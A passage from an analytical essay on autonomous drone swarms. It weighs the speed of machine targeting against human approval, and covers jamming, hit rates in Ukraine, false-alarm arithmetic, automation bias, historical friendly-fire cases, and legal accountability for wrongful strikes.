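But most of those people don't choose targets. Even if software replaces the pilots, somebody still has to charge the batteries and fit the explosives. The "one person" in OFFSET also had a good deal of help. Team members changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the computer that passed on orders. Somebody also had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones that had been "neutralised".

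If software flies 20 drones, four people can check the queue of 20 targets in a minute, and the army still needs far fewer people than if each drone had its own pilot. Swarmer's reported attack with one operator and three drones divided the work in a similar way, and the company says it has since tested swarms of up to 25 drones.

Human approval would take much more time for the swarms of thousands that some NATO officers expect. At 12 seconds each, a thousand separate targets would take 200 minutes of human work, so an army would need 200 people to judge them within one minute. At that size, requiring a person to approve every target would limit the attack. Supporters of human approval would have to accept smaller or slower attacks, which some of them would welcome.

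### When delay gives leaders time

Delay is usually a disadvantage once two armies are fighting, but in a crisis between states that are not yet at war, it can stop an accident from escalating.

Suppose two states have armed swarms on either side of a disputed strait, both with orders to answer any attack at once. One swarm mistakes a patrol boat's turn for the start of an attack and hits the boat. The other swarm strikes back, and the first replies. If each reply takes five seconds, ten replies take less than a minute, and neither government yet knows what started the exchange. If a person must first spend two minutes getting authority for each reply, the same ten take about 20 minutes, and a minister may have intervened by phone before they are over.

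The operator's 12-second check does little to help here, because nobody can settle a diplomatic crisis in that time, and an operator who sees missiles coming from the other side will probably approve firing back. Requesting authority from above provides a more useful delay, though it looked like a waste of time when the target was a rocket launcher. A government could therefore have senior officials approve attacks during a crisis, and pass that power down to operators if a war begins.

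Supporters of faster swarms can answer that a state may lose its ships while it waits for permission. If both governments believe this, each has a reason to strike early, and the delay that was supposed to calm the crisis could make it worse. The experiments above cannot settle the question, because none involved two governments deciding whether to hold back.

But the danger to the ships is mainly a reason for fast defence. A state could let software shoot down incoming missiles within seconds and still require a person's approval before attacking the ships that fired them.

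## Lost links, misses and wrong targets

An attack can fail because the weapon never reaches its target, or because it hits something nobody should have attacked. When armies and manufacturers publish success rates, they nearly always mean the share of weapons that arrive. Fink and Westlake, who develop swarm software, also count it as a failure when a system navigates perfectly but strikes the wrong target. The two failures need separate scores, because a change that lets more drones finish their attacks also lets more of them hit the wrong target.

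### Why jamming defeats hand steering

A pilot who steers a drone by hand needs a two-way radio link to receive video and send commands. A jammer broadcasts so much power on the same frequencies that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal.

The link tends to fail as a drone dives towards a vehicle, because trees, buildings and hills then block its signal. CSIS reports that Russian units also put portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 10 to 15 seconds to cross that distance, and the pilot may see nothing during that time. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds, in which a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres.

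Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, he writes that when his team's pilots expected to lose the signal near the ground, they sometimes flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped momentum would carry it there. This made it much harder to hit anything as small as a doorway. Ukrainian infantry also caused trouble for the pilots, because when they heard a drone they often switched on a portable jammer without waiting to find out whose it was.

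Terminal guidance can keep a drone on target when its link fails. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a strike by a drone launched about 20 kilometres from its target, in which the link was spotty but the software kept its lock on the vehicle. But some jammers cover much larger areas than portable ones, and if they cut the link before anyone has found a target, the software has nothing to follow.

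Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using a radio link, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70 per cent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But Jajcay, who never flew these drones himself, writes that the cable can snag on obstacles, and that the drone can't easily circle a target or double back without tangling it. In 2025, a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range.

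The cable is better than terminal guidance for keeping a person in control, because the operator can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away if a child runs into view. Heavy jamming prevents an operator who relies on terminal guidance from doing either.

### One hundred flights

An example with invented figures shows how much of the jamming problem each arrangement solves. In 70 of 100 flights, the radio link survives as far as the last stretch. In 28 of those 70, or 40 per cent, it also survives the last stretch.

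| Arrangement | What it needs from the link | Flights that can finish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand | A link to the very end | 28 |
| Point-and-click with terminal guidance | A link until the operator has marked the target | 70 |
| Full autonomy | No link after launch | 100 |

The 28 is 70 multiplied by 0.4. The 100 is an upper limit because it reflects only that a lost link doesn't stop the drone. Flat batteries, bad weather and faulty explosives can still stop it, and it may find nothing to attack.

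Terminal guidance saves 42 flights that would be lost under hand steering, and a person still chooses every target. Full autonomy lets another 30 complete their attacks, but in those flights the link failed before anyone could mark a target. The software has to find one and nobody can check it, so these attacks have the least protection against a wrong target.

Full autonomy adds more if the link usually fails earlier. If the link survives to the last stretch in only 20 flights out of 100, terminal guidance can finish 20 and full autonomy adds 80. An army that cites jamming to justify letting machines select targets should be able to say where on the route it loses the link. If most losses come in the final few hundred metres, terminal guidance already deals with them. In the first example, a cable would do as well as terminal guidance if it stayed intact in 70 flights out of 100.

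### Hit rates in Ukraine

Jajcay kept statistics on his team's sorties. In 43 per cent of them, the drone hit the intended target and its charge exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. About 3 per cent failed because of unannounced jamming by his own side, and at least another 3 per cent because of interference from other drones. In about 10 per cent, the drone hit the target but the charge didn't explode. That leaves roughly a tenth for crashes, dead batteries and everything else. The team also declined some missions because of weather, faults or known jamming, and if those count as failures, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent.

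These figures come from one team in one of the hardest sectors of the front. But Jajcay was not selling drones, and he says exactly what he counted as a hit.

CSIS gives a much wider range in its March 2025 paper on Ukraine's use of AI, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers. Front-line operators said most missions with small, cheap drones have a 10 to 15 per cent success rate, and very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Several interviewees said autonomous navigation raises the rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine.

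CSIS concludes that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, although its figures allow for anything from three and a half to eight times. The interviewees agreed with one another, but some of them make the equipment, and the paper doesn't include a flight count. It also describes a looser standard of success than Jajcay's. Operators expect these drones to land within a "reasonable impact radius", close enough to hit a tank but not necessarily at its weakest point.

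Jajcay's figures allow a rough check of the range that CSIS heard. Various radio problems ended about 37 per cent of his team's sorties. If terminal guidance had saved all of them, and the same share of charges had failed to explode, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43 to about 73 per cent. That is within the CSIS range, but it generously assumes that the pilot had already marked a target each time the signal was lost, so the real gain would have been smaller. Even a rise to 73 per cent is less than a doubling, because the team started from a fairly high rate. Terminal guidance probably helps a novice far more than a good pilot.

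The equipment has changed since Jajcay's tour. The newsletter Trench Art argues that AI guidance, which small drones received on a large scale from 2025 and longer-range ones from 2026, has largely solved the problem he described. That may be an overstatement, because the National Guard was still moving to cable in September 2026.

Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026) describes a trial in which Ukraine's defence ministry and its technology agency Brave1 tested seven companies' drones against a common standard. The drones had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and strike it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

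Three attempts are too few to distinguish a good drone from a mediocre one. A drone that hits half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing this test, and one that hits 80 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance. Six passes out of seven suggest that the drones as a group hit more than half the time. The published scenario mentions one vehicle and no decoys or civilian traffic, so it tested whether drones could reach a target, not whether they could identify the right one.

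The ministry also says that hits with AI-guided drones have increased tenfold since the start of 2026. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* repeats the claim, but neither account gives the number of hits or launches. Hits could have increased tenfold because Ukraine launched ten times as many of these drones, even if the drones themselves did not improve. The starting number may also have been low. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

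Launch figures have a similar limitation. A defence source told Janes (2026), the military publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. If the source is right, Ukraine used Hornets heavily, but the figure doesn't show how many hit anything or what they hit.

### Six thousand autonomous strikes

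The largest public claim about autonomous attack in Ukraine comes from Auterion, the company behind the tank demonstration in Maryland. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that drones with the company's technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. InternetUA relays the article, in which a representative of Ukraine's armed forces said he was unable to comment. RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, also reports the number but takes it from Meier, so he is the only source for it.

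"Autonomous" here probably refers to the end of the flight more than the choice of target. Meier himself says a commander still checks every target. According to the same article, the company's drones in Ukraine have attacked individually, not as swarms. Janes (2026) describes Skynode S, the Auterion equipment now going into 50,000 more drones for Ukraine, as providing terminal guidance. Auterion (2026) promised "terminal guidance today and a software path to swarming" when deliveries began in July. Most of the 6,000 strikes therefore seem to be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

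Meier makes a smaller claim that is more relevant to target selection. He says drones with a newer version of the technology have made hundreds of strikes using automatic target recognition, in which software helps identify the target. If a person checked each target, the strikes are evidence only of how the software and people perform together.

Nobody can calculate a hit rate from the 6,000 figure either. The Straits Times reports that Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of its strike kits, but some may be in storage, and others may have been lost on drones that never got near a target. If Meier's count is right, it is good evidence of widespread use, but it doesn't show that 6,000 machines selected their own targets or selected them well.

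### Ten targets among a thousand objects

Strikes on wrong targets are harder to count than lost drones, partly because the attacker may never learn what the drone hit. But simple arithmetic shows why such strikes can be common even with good software.

Suppose a swarm searches an area with 1,000 possible targets, of which 10 are real. Its software detects 90 per cent of the real targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 990 objects. It therefore selects 9 real targets and about 10 false ones, so more than half of the objects it selects for attack are wrong.

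This software classified 989 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so its maker could advertise it as 99 per cent accurate. But real targets are rare. If the same software searched an area with 10 real targets and only 90 other objects, it would still find 9 targets but raise only about one false alarm, so about nine in ten of its attacks would be correct. A general claim about accuracy is therefore almost useless to a commander who doesn't know how many other objects are in the area.

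If a reviewer then checks each detection before the attack and passes 90 per cent of the real targets, the value of the review depends on how many false alarms the reviewer rejects.

| | Real targets attacked | Wrong objects attacked | Share of attacks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Reviewer rejects 80% of false alarms | 8.1 | 2.0 | 80% |
| Reviewer rejects 20% of false alarms | 8.1 | 7.9 | 51% |

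Both reviewers lose about one real target, but the careful one prevents about eight wrong attacks and the careless one only two. Both arrangements formally have a human in the loop. To know which one it has, an army must measure how often its reviewers reject false alarms, along with the other conditions for a real approval.

Better software can do the same job as a careful reviewer. If the false-alarm rate fell from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, about 82 per cent of attacks would be correct with nobody checking, and the swarm would still find 9 real targets. Supporters of machine selection can reasonably say that engineers may achieve this. But adding a careful reviewer would raise the share of correct attacks to about 95 per cent, so better software alone wouldn't make the reviewer redundant.

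Some false alarms are harder to reject than others, which the calculation doesn't account for. A person can easily tell a school bus from a tank, but an inflatable tank may fool both the person and the software, especially if the person sees only the image that fooled the software. CSIS says in one passage that AI helps drones see through decoys and camouflage, and in another that these still confuse recognition software and human operators. Both statements can be true, because each side keeps changing its decoys.

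### Reviewers who agree too easily

Automation bias could make the careful reviewer in the table perform like the careless one. Two recent experiments tested how much people trust software on military tasks.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had people play the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw pictures of enemies and civilians, judged which each picture showed and chose whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

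Making operators record their own judgement before the software shows its answer, as is commonly suggested, may not stop them from deferring to it. The participants in this experiment judged first, and most still deferred. However, the task was deliberately uncertain, and someone with a clear view of a bus might have kept to their own judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found a less uniform pattern when they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. These results suggest that a short course on a new targeting system might make a crew worse at checking it if the course covers what the software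 can do but not how it fails.

Neither experiment used trained drone crews in combat, so the percentages don't transfer to a battlefield. Soldiers have more practice and more at stake, but they are also more tired and may have seen the software be right 200 times before it is wrong.

### Patriot and Iran Air 655

Two much older cases involved real weapons and trained crews. Opponents of autonomous weapons tend to cite one of them, and supporters the other.

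In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

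Ten days later, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system had taken the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a war zone with some 60 Patriot units. The units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and the two friendly aircraft in that war, so nearly one engagement in five was against the wrong target. As in the example with 1,000 objects, this share was high because the sky held far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles.

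On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner had left an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, but the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded it as climbing, and that the airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code. The captain gave the order to fire about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

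In the Patriot cases, software produced the wrong label and people failed to correct it. On the *Vincennes*, the sensors correctly recorded the aircraft's climb, but people under stress misreported it. The display also contributed to the error. It gave the altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so a sailor had to compare successive readings during a gunfight.

The Aegis data were correct, but an autonomous Aegis would have spared the airliner only if the people who wrote its firing rule had given the right facts enough weight. A rule that protected every aircraft sending a civilian code would have saved Flight 655, though an enemy pilot could have abused it. A rule that treated any aircraft as hostile if it came from that airport, flew towards the ship and ignored warnings would have killed the same 290 people.

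These cases can't establish whether people or machines make more mistakes, because nobody has a comparable record of what the other would have done. They do suggest that people don't reliably stop a machine's error when they have the power to, or reliably read accurate instruments. In the Tornado case, waiting a little longer might well have saved two lives, but it would have put the battery at some risk if the target had really been a missile.

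### One mistake, many drones

A swarm whose members all run the same software adds a risk that a single Patriot battery or cruiser does not have.

A program might mistake a farm tractor with a long pipe on its roof for a rocket launcher. If ten operators looked at the tractor separately, one or two might make the same mistake, but the others would probably notice that it was pulling a plough and doubt that it was a launcher. Ten copies of the program, seeing the tractor from similar angles, would probably all misidentify it.

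This makes voting among drones less useful. A designer might require three drones to agree before any of them attacks. If each drone is wrong about 1 per cent of harmless vehicles and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about only one harmless vehicle in a million. If their errors are identical, the figure stays at one in a hundred. A supervisor who sees three drones flag the same tractor may also take this for confirmation, just as Ramos trusted three matching reports in the 2009 firefight.

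Shared faults can make the worst mission much worse without changing the average number of errors. In 100 missions of ten attacks each, an independent error rate of 1 per cent would produce about ten wrong attacks, mostly in different missions. If the errors were fully shared, all ten could happen in one mission against one village, before anybody had assessed the first strike. A coordination fault can also spread between drones that see different things, as when a V2U attacks out of turn and its followers follow it.

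Human errors can spread through a group too. The sailors on the *Vincennes* heard one another's mistaken reports, and soldiers with the same poor training will make the same mistakes. Software has the advantage that engineers can correct every copy once they know about a fault, but they can't do so during a ten-minute attack, especially with the link down.

An enemy can deliberately look for faults that many drones share. A trick that makes one drone attack the wrong target may work on thousands. Gallego (2026), an American senator, wrote to the Pentagon in June about its revision of Directive 3000.09, concerned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems into killing friendly troops or civilians. The motive could be political, because an allied country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. This is a possibility, not a reported event, but it means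 that an accident rate measured in peacetime may be too low.

A commander can reduce the danger by mixing drones that use different software or sensors, or by sending one drone first and holding the rest until someone has seen what it hit. But mixed fleets are harder to maintain, and a launcher may get away while the other drones wait. A human reviewer also helps, mainly because a person is likely to make different mistakes from the program.

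### What testing can't cover

An army can find many of these faults by testing the swarm before using it, but it takes many tests to show that an error is rare. If a drone makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its makers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

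Those results apply only to conditions like the ones in the test. A modest list of conditions might include ten types of vehicle, six kinds of weather, four seasons, five kinds of terrain and three degrees of damage or camouflage. That makes 3,600 combinations, and 300 trials of each would take more than a million flights. Engineers can and should run many of these trials in simulation, but a simulator contains only what somebody thought to put in it, and nobody would have thought to include a tractor with a pipe on its roof.

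The white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial were one such surprise. InternetUA, citing Bloomberg, reports that a defence official said companies still have to adapt their target recognition to different surroundings, to spare civilian objects and to identify military ones reliably.

Good results for terminal guidance give only weak support to claims about target selection, which is a broader task and harder to test. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that machine learning is simpler to put on drones when the task is specific and predictable, and gives terminal guidance as an example. When a drone follows a marked truck for ten seconds, a tester can see at once whether it hit the truck. Deciding which trucks in a district belong to an army is much more open-ended, and testers would sometimes disagree about the answer.

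Long flights introduce errors that short trials can miss. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gives the example of a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres by itself. A system error along the way could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians, so he doubts that the operator will disappear even in the medium term. Even a weapon whose search works correctly fails if it searches the wrong area, and a two-kilometre trial like the Ukrainian one would not reveal that fault.

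The battlefield also changes after the test. Each side invents new camouflage and decoys, so developers must keep retraining their recognition software on fresh data from the front, according to CSIS. But retraining can change how a program handles objects it used to identify correctly, so strictly speaking, each update is a new program that needs to be tested again. An army that updates its software every week will adapt quickly but know less about the version it is flying. In his letter, Gallego asks the Pentagon how it will balance speed and safety, since the presidential memorandum ordering the Directive's revision allowed only 90 days for it.

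Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly object that nobody tests soldiers in 3,600 combinations of weather and terrain either, yet armies send them into towns they have never seen and expect them to cope. Soldiers often cope, though not reliably, and a confused soldier can stop and ask. Designers can build some of that caution into software by making it hold fire when a scene looks unlike its training data. The software can miss such differences too, so this safeguard also needs testing.

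An army can still learn a good deal from trials if it limits its conclusions to the conditions it tested. A thousand trials against warships on the open sea can support using a swarm against warships there, but not in a harbour full of ferries, even if the software is the same and every trial succeeded.

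## Who answers for a wrongful attack

Armies will hit some wrong targets whether people or machines choose the targets, and somebody then has to answer for the deaths. A court may convict a soldier, a state may pay compensation, or a commander may have to explain what went wrong and lose the job. A state may owe money for a death even when nobody deserves prison for it.

### An ambulance at dusk

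Suppose a drone destroys an ambulance near a besieged town at dusk, killing the driver, a nurse and two patients. The ambulance was a converted van of a model the enemy also uses to carry troops, and mud covered most of the red cross on its roof. The drone's software labelled it a military truck with 90 per cent confidence.

The company that wrote the software knew from its tests that at dusk the program mistook 3 per cent of civilian vans for military trucks, and it had told the defence ministry so in a long report. The company could have fixed the fault, or made the software ignore vans in poor light. The ministry could have banned the use of the drones at dusk, but it bought them and took no action on the report. The hospital had sent army headquarters the ambulance's route an hour before the strike, but nobody passed it to the drone unit.

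All this stays the same however the drone works. The table shows what changes.

| | Point-and-click | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the operator knew** | What the live picture and the label showed | That the drone had picked a truck | Nothing after launch |
| **What the operator could have done** | Zoomed in, asked headquarters or refused | Stopped the drone within ten seconds | Nothing after launch |
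| **What the commander knew** | The general situation and the operator's report | The situation at launch, and any later news | The situation at launch |
| **What the commander could have done** | Given the operator more time and the hospital's message | Forbidden attacks on vans, or recalled the drone | Forbidden attacks on vans, or not launched |
| **What record remains** | The picture, the label and the click | The limits, the alert and the lack of a stop order | The limits and the software version |

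Under point-and-click control, the operator looked at the van for six seconds, read the label and clicked. The operator might have seen a corner of the red cross by looking longer. If three more targets were waiting and the operator had orders to keep up, much of the fault lies with whoever gave those orders.

Under supervised autonomy, the drone reported its target and the operator, who was watching nine other drones, did nothing. The record would be the same whether the operator had studied the picture and agreed with the drone's label or had been looking at another drone.

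In the fully autonomous version, the drone took off two hours before the strike and soon lost its link. When the hospital's message arrived an hour later, nobody could reach the drone. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Headquarters could have known the target was not military and still been unable to cancel the attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that a gap in time between authorising an attack and carrying it out lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did, and in this version the commander could do so truthfully.

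### When a mistake is a crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a high standard for conviction. Under Article 30, unless another rule provides otherwise, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence, such as a death, if they meant to cause it or were aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge.

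The ICC would almost certainly acquit an operator who honestly mistook the ambulance for a troop carrier, even if looking for only six seconds was careless, because the operator didn't intend to attack an ambulance. Case Matrix Network, a legal resource on war crimes, notes that the mental elements in Article 30 do not include recklessness or gross negligence. Additional Protocol I also makes attacks on civilians a grave breach only when someone commits them "wilfully", though lawyers disagree about whether that word covers recklessness. A country's own military courts can often punish lesser faults, such as neglect of duty, and they are more likely to hear a case about a careless click.

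The click identifies who attacked and when, which is very useful to a prosecutor if the operator saw the red cross and attacked anyway. It helps much less if the operator made an honest mistake, because the ICC can't convict them.

When no person selected the target, a prosecutor has to ask what the commander knew at launch, and the answer may depend on statistics. In the earlier example of ten drones searching a town for six hours, the average mission would produce three false targets. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 95 per cent, so a commander who had read those figures could hardly claim to be surprised when the drones hit a civilian vehicle. Over open country, where the chance was about one in 200, the same commander could fairly say that such a strike was unexpected.

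Even 95 per cent might not be enough, because the Statute refers to a consequence that "will" occur, and judges may want something close to certainty. The prosecutor would also have to find a crime that fits the facts, since the commander never aimed at this ambulance. The nearest fit is probably the Protocol's grave breach of launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. The case gets much stronger if the commander learns that the software has hit an ambulance and sends the software out unchanged the next evening.

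### Command responsibility needs someone else's crime

Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers commanders who fail to control their forces. A commander is guilty if forces under their effective control committed crimes, and the commander knew or "should have known" about the crimes but failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or report them for investigation. "Should have known" is a lower standard than the one in Article 30, so a commander can't avoid guilt by choosing not to find out.

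Mettraux, in *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility*, defines command responsibility as liability for crimes committed by subordinates. A drone can't commit a crime, because it can't form an intent. If a drone chose by itself to attack an ambulance, there would normally be no subordinate's crime for the commander to have prevented, so the doctrine would not apply in a case where people might most want it to.

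Article 28 also fails to make the commander liable under point-and-click control if the operator made an honest mistake, because the operator committed no crime. It does make the commander liable if a crew attacks ambulances on purpose and the commander never looks at the strike videos that show it. If an army lets machines select targets and doesn't investigate what they hit, its commanders can remain ignorant of wrongful attacks, and Article 28 may not apply, even though it would punish the same ignorance of a human crew's crimes.

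The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains that commanders can still violate humanitarian law when their conduct isn't a war crime under the ICC's definitions. Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. A commander who released the drone without asking headquarters about medical traffic may have broken that rule. The army could discipline or dismiss the commander for it without proving intent.

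### What the state owes

State responsibility depends least on who picked the target. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict must pay compensation for violating the rules "if the case demands", and it is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* reaches the same result through Article 4 of the general rules on state responsibility. The conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own, so when a military command fields an autonomous system, it doesn't matter who or what carried out the act. The army launched the drone in all three versions of the ambulance case, so the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

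The families may still get nothing, because Article 91 applies only if the state violated the rules. An attacker who took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake may not have violated any. If an operator had carefully selected the target, the state could argue that a trained person looked and was deceived by the mud. If the machine selected it, the state would have to defend the whole plan, including the unread test report. Machine selection could therefore make a violation easier to prove in some cases, if the families can obtain the plan.

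Enforcement is a bigger problem. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes that humanitarian law has no binding forum of its own. It also describes legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would make states liable for harm from autonomous weapons precisely because no individual acted with the required intent. This would suit the ambulance case, since the families would not need to find a guilty soldier. But a state may treat compensation as part of the weapon's cost and keep using it.

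### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

Of these legal routes, only a weapons review could have saved the people in the ambulance. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer who read the company's report could have approved the drone for use in daylight and forbidden its use at dusk wherever civilians drive vans.

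The reviewer would also have to turn a legal doubt into a number. Under Article 52, if it is doubtful whether an object normally used for civilian purposes is helping the enemy, the attacker must presume that it isn't. A soldier who is unsure can wait, but the drone needs a threshold, and months earlier someone in an office had set this one to attack at 85 per cent confidence or more. That person made one of the decisions that killed the nurse. Under full autonomy, the review may be the last time anyone examines how the drone distinguishes a van from a troop carrier. A reviewer of a point-and-click system can count on the operator to catch some errors, but only if testers have measured how many real operators catch.

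The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that Article 36 doesn't specify how to review a new weapon, but in its commentary on the Protocol it interprets the article as requiring states to set up internal procedures. The ICRC's *Review of new weapons*, an undated page written after its 2006 guide to such reviews, says that only a few countries are known to have formal mechanisms. A state would also have to repeat the review whenever an update changed the recognition software.

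### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that the trouble goes deeper than the law. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004, arguing that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, and Robert Sparrow extended the argument to lethal autonomous weapons in 2007. Applied to weapons, it goes roughly as follows:

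1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they could control or foresee it.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control what an autonomous weapon will attack.
3. The developer is therefore not to blame, as long as the weapon works as specified and its buyers know its limits.
4. The commander is not to blame either, having neither chosen the victim nor been able to predict the choice.
5. The machine can't be to blame, because punishment means nothing to it.
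6. So nobody is to blame for the death.
7. It is wrong to fight with a weapon when nobody can answer for the people it kills.

The argument relies on a comparison with ordinary tools. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that people usually hold the operator responsible for what a tool does, and sometimes the manufacturer if the tool departs from its specification. The autonomous drone had no operator when it attacked, and it did not depart from its specification, because the report included an error rate of 3 per cent.

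The usual reply is that the commander who releases the weapon is responsible. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) takes up Sparrow's case of an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. The commander chose to activate the weapon and knew that it would then work alone, so the commander could foresee that it might make an error. This seems right but incomplete. We blame a drunk driver for taking the risk, even though the driver doesn't know which pedestrian the car will hit. The premise about prediction is also too strong for a drone like this one. Nobody could predict that it would hit this ambulance, but the company had measured how often it would make this kind of mistake.

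The reply works only if the commander knew the risk or ought to have known it. In the ambulance case the 3 per cent figure was in a ministry file, and if nobody had told the commander, the blame shifts towards the officials who kept it. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions leads to the use of any such weapon, so "a chain of responsibility is always present". But if each person in the chain made only a small, understandable mistake, there may be nobody who did something bad enough to punish. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful weapons, have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. That rules out blaming the drone but doesn't settle which person is accountable.

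Another reply is that states are liable whatever the software did. State liability meets the families' claim for money and an admission, but not a demand that someone be punished.

There is probably no moral gap when a commander knowingly releases a weapon that is likely to hit civilians. A legal gap can still remain, because the ICC's rules require more than knowledge of the risk. That gap also exists under point-and-click control, because an operator who makes an honest mistake goes free too. But the operator can explain the decision. After the 2009 firefight, for example, a superior could ask Ramos why he had believed the reports. An investigator can examine a drone's software but can't question it in the same way.

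### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in 2018. They wanted to know when people have meaningful control over a machine, whether or not anyone presses a button. *Meaningful human control* (2021) sets out their two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system, including the people in it, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
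- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have.

Tracking concerns what a system would have done if the facts had been different. A system that tracks the reason "spare the wounded" attacks a van carrying troops but holds fire if the same van is carrying patients. The test is how reliably the system's behaviour changes with the reasons, so a single error doesn't prove that it fails, but regularly attacking vans at dusk, whoever is inside, does.

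A drone strike can serve one human reason well and another badly. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to the action, and distal reasons, the broader purposes behind it. The operator's proximal reason was to hit the marked van, and the point-and-click drone did that. The distal reason was to stop enemy troops without killing the wounded, which the strike failed to serve. Better terminal guidance would improve only how well the drone serves the proximal reason.

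In the ambulance case, tracing fails because no single person knew enough to prevent the strike, although the army and its supplier together did. The developer knew about the software's weakness at dusk but did not understand the battle. The commander did, but had never heard of the weakness. The ministry could fix this by making sure that the commander has read and understood the test results before launch.

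An operator who clicks to approve a target might still meet neither of these conditions if they trust its label without knowing how it can be wrong. A weapon that attacks only warships, in waters its commander has checked and with error rates the commander understands, might meet both without anyone approving the target. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that when an operator isn't at fault, responsibility may move to designers or others who failed to understand the system properly. These conditions are harder to use as a legal rule than a requirement that someone click, because a court would have to decide what counts as "proper" understanding, whereas it can easily establish whether somebody clicked.

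### The operator who takes the blame

Blame doesn't always move up the chain when it should. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how it can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

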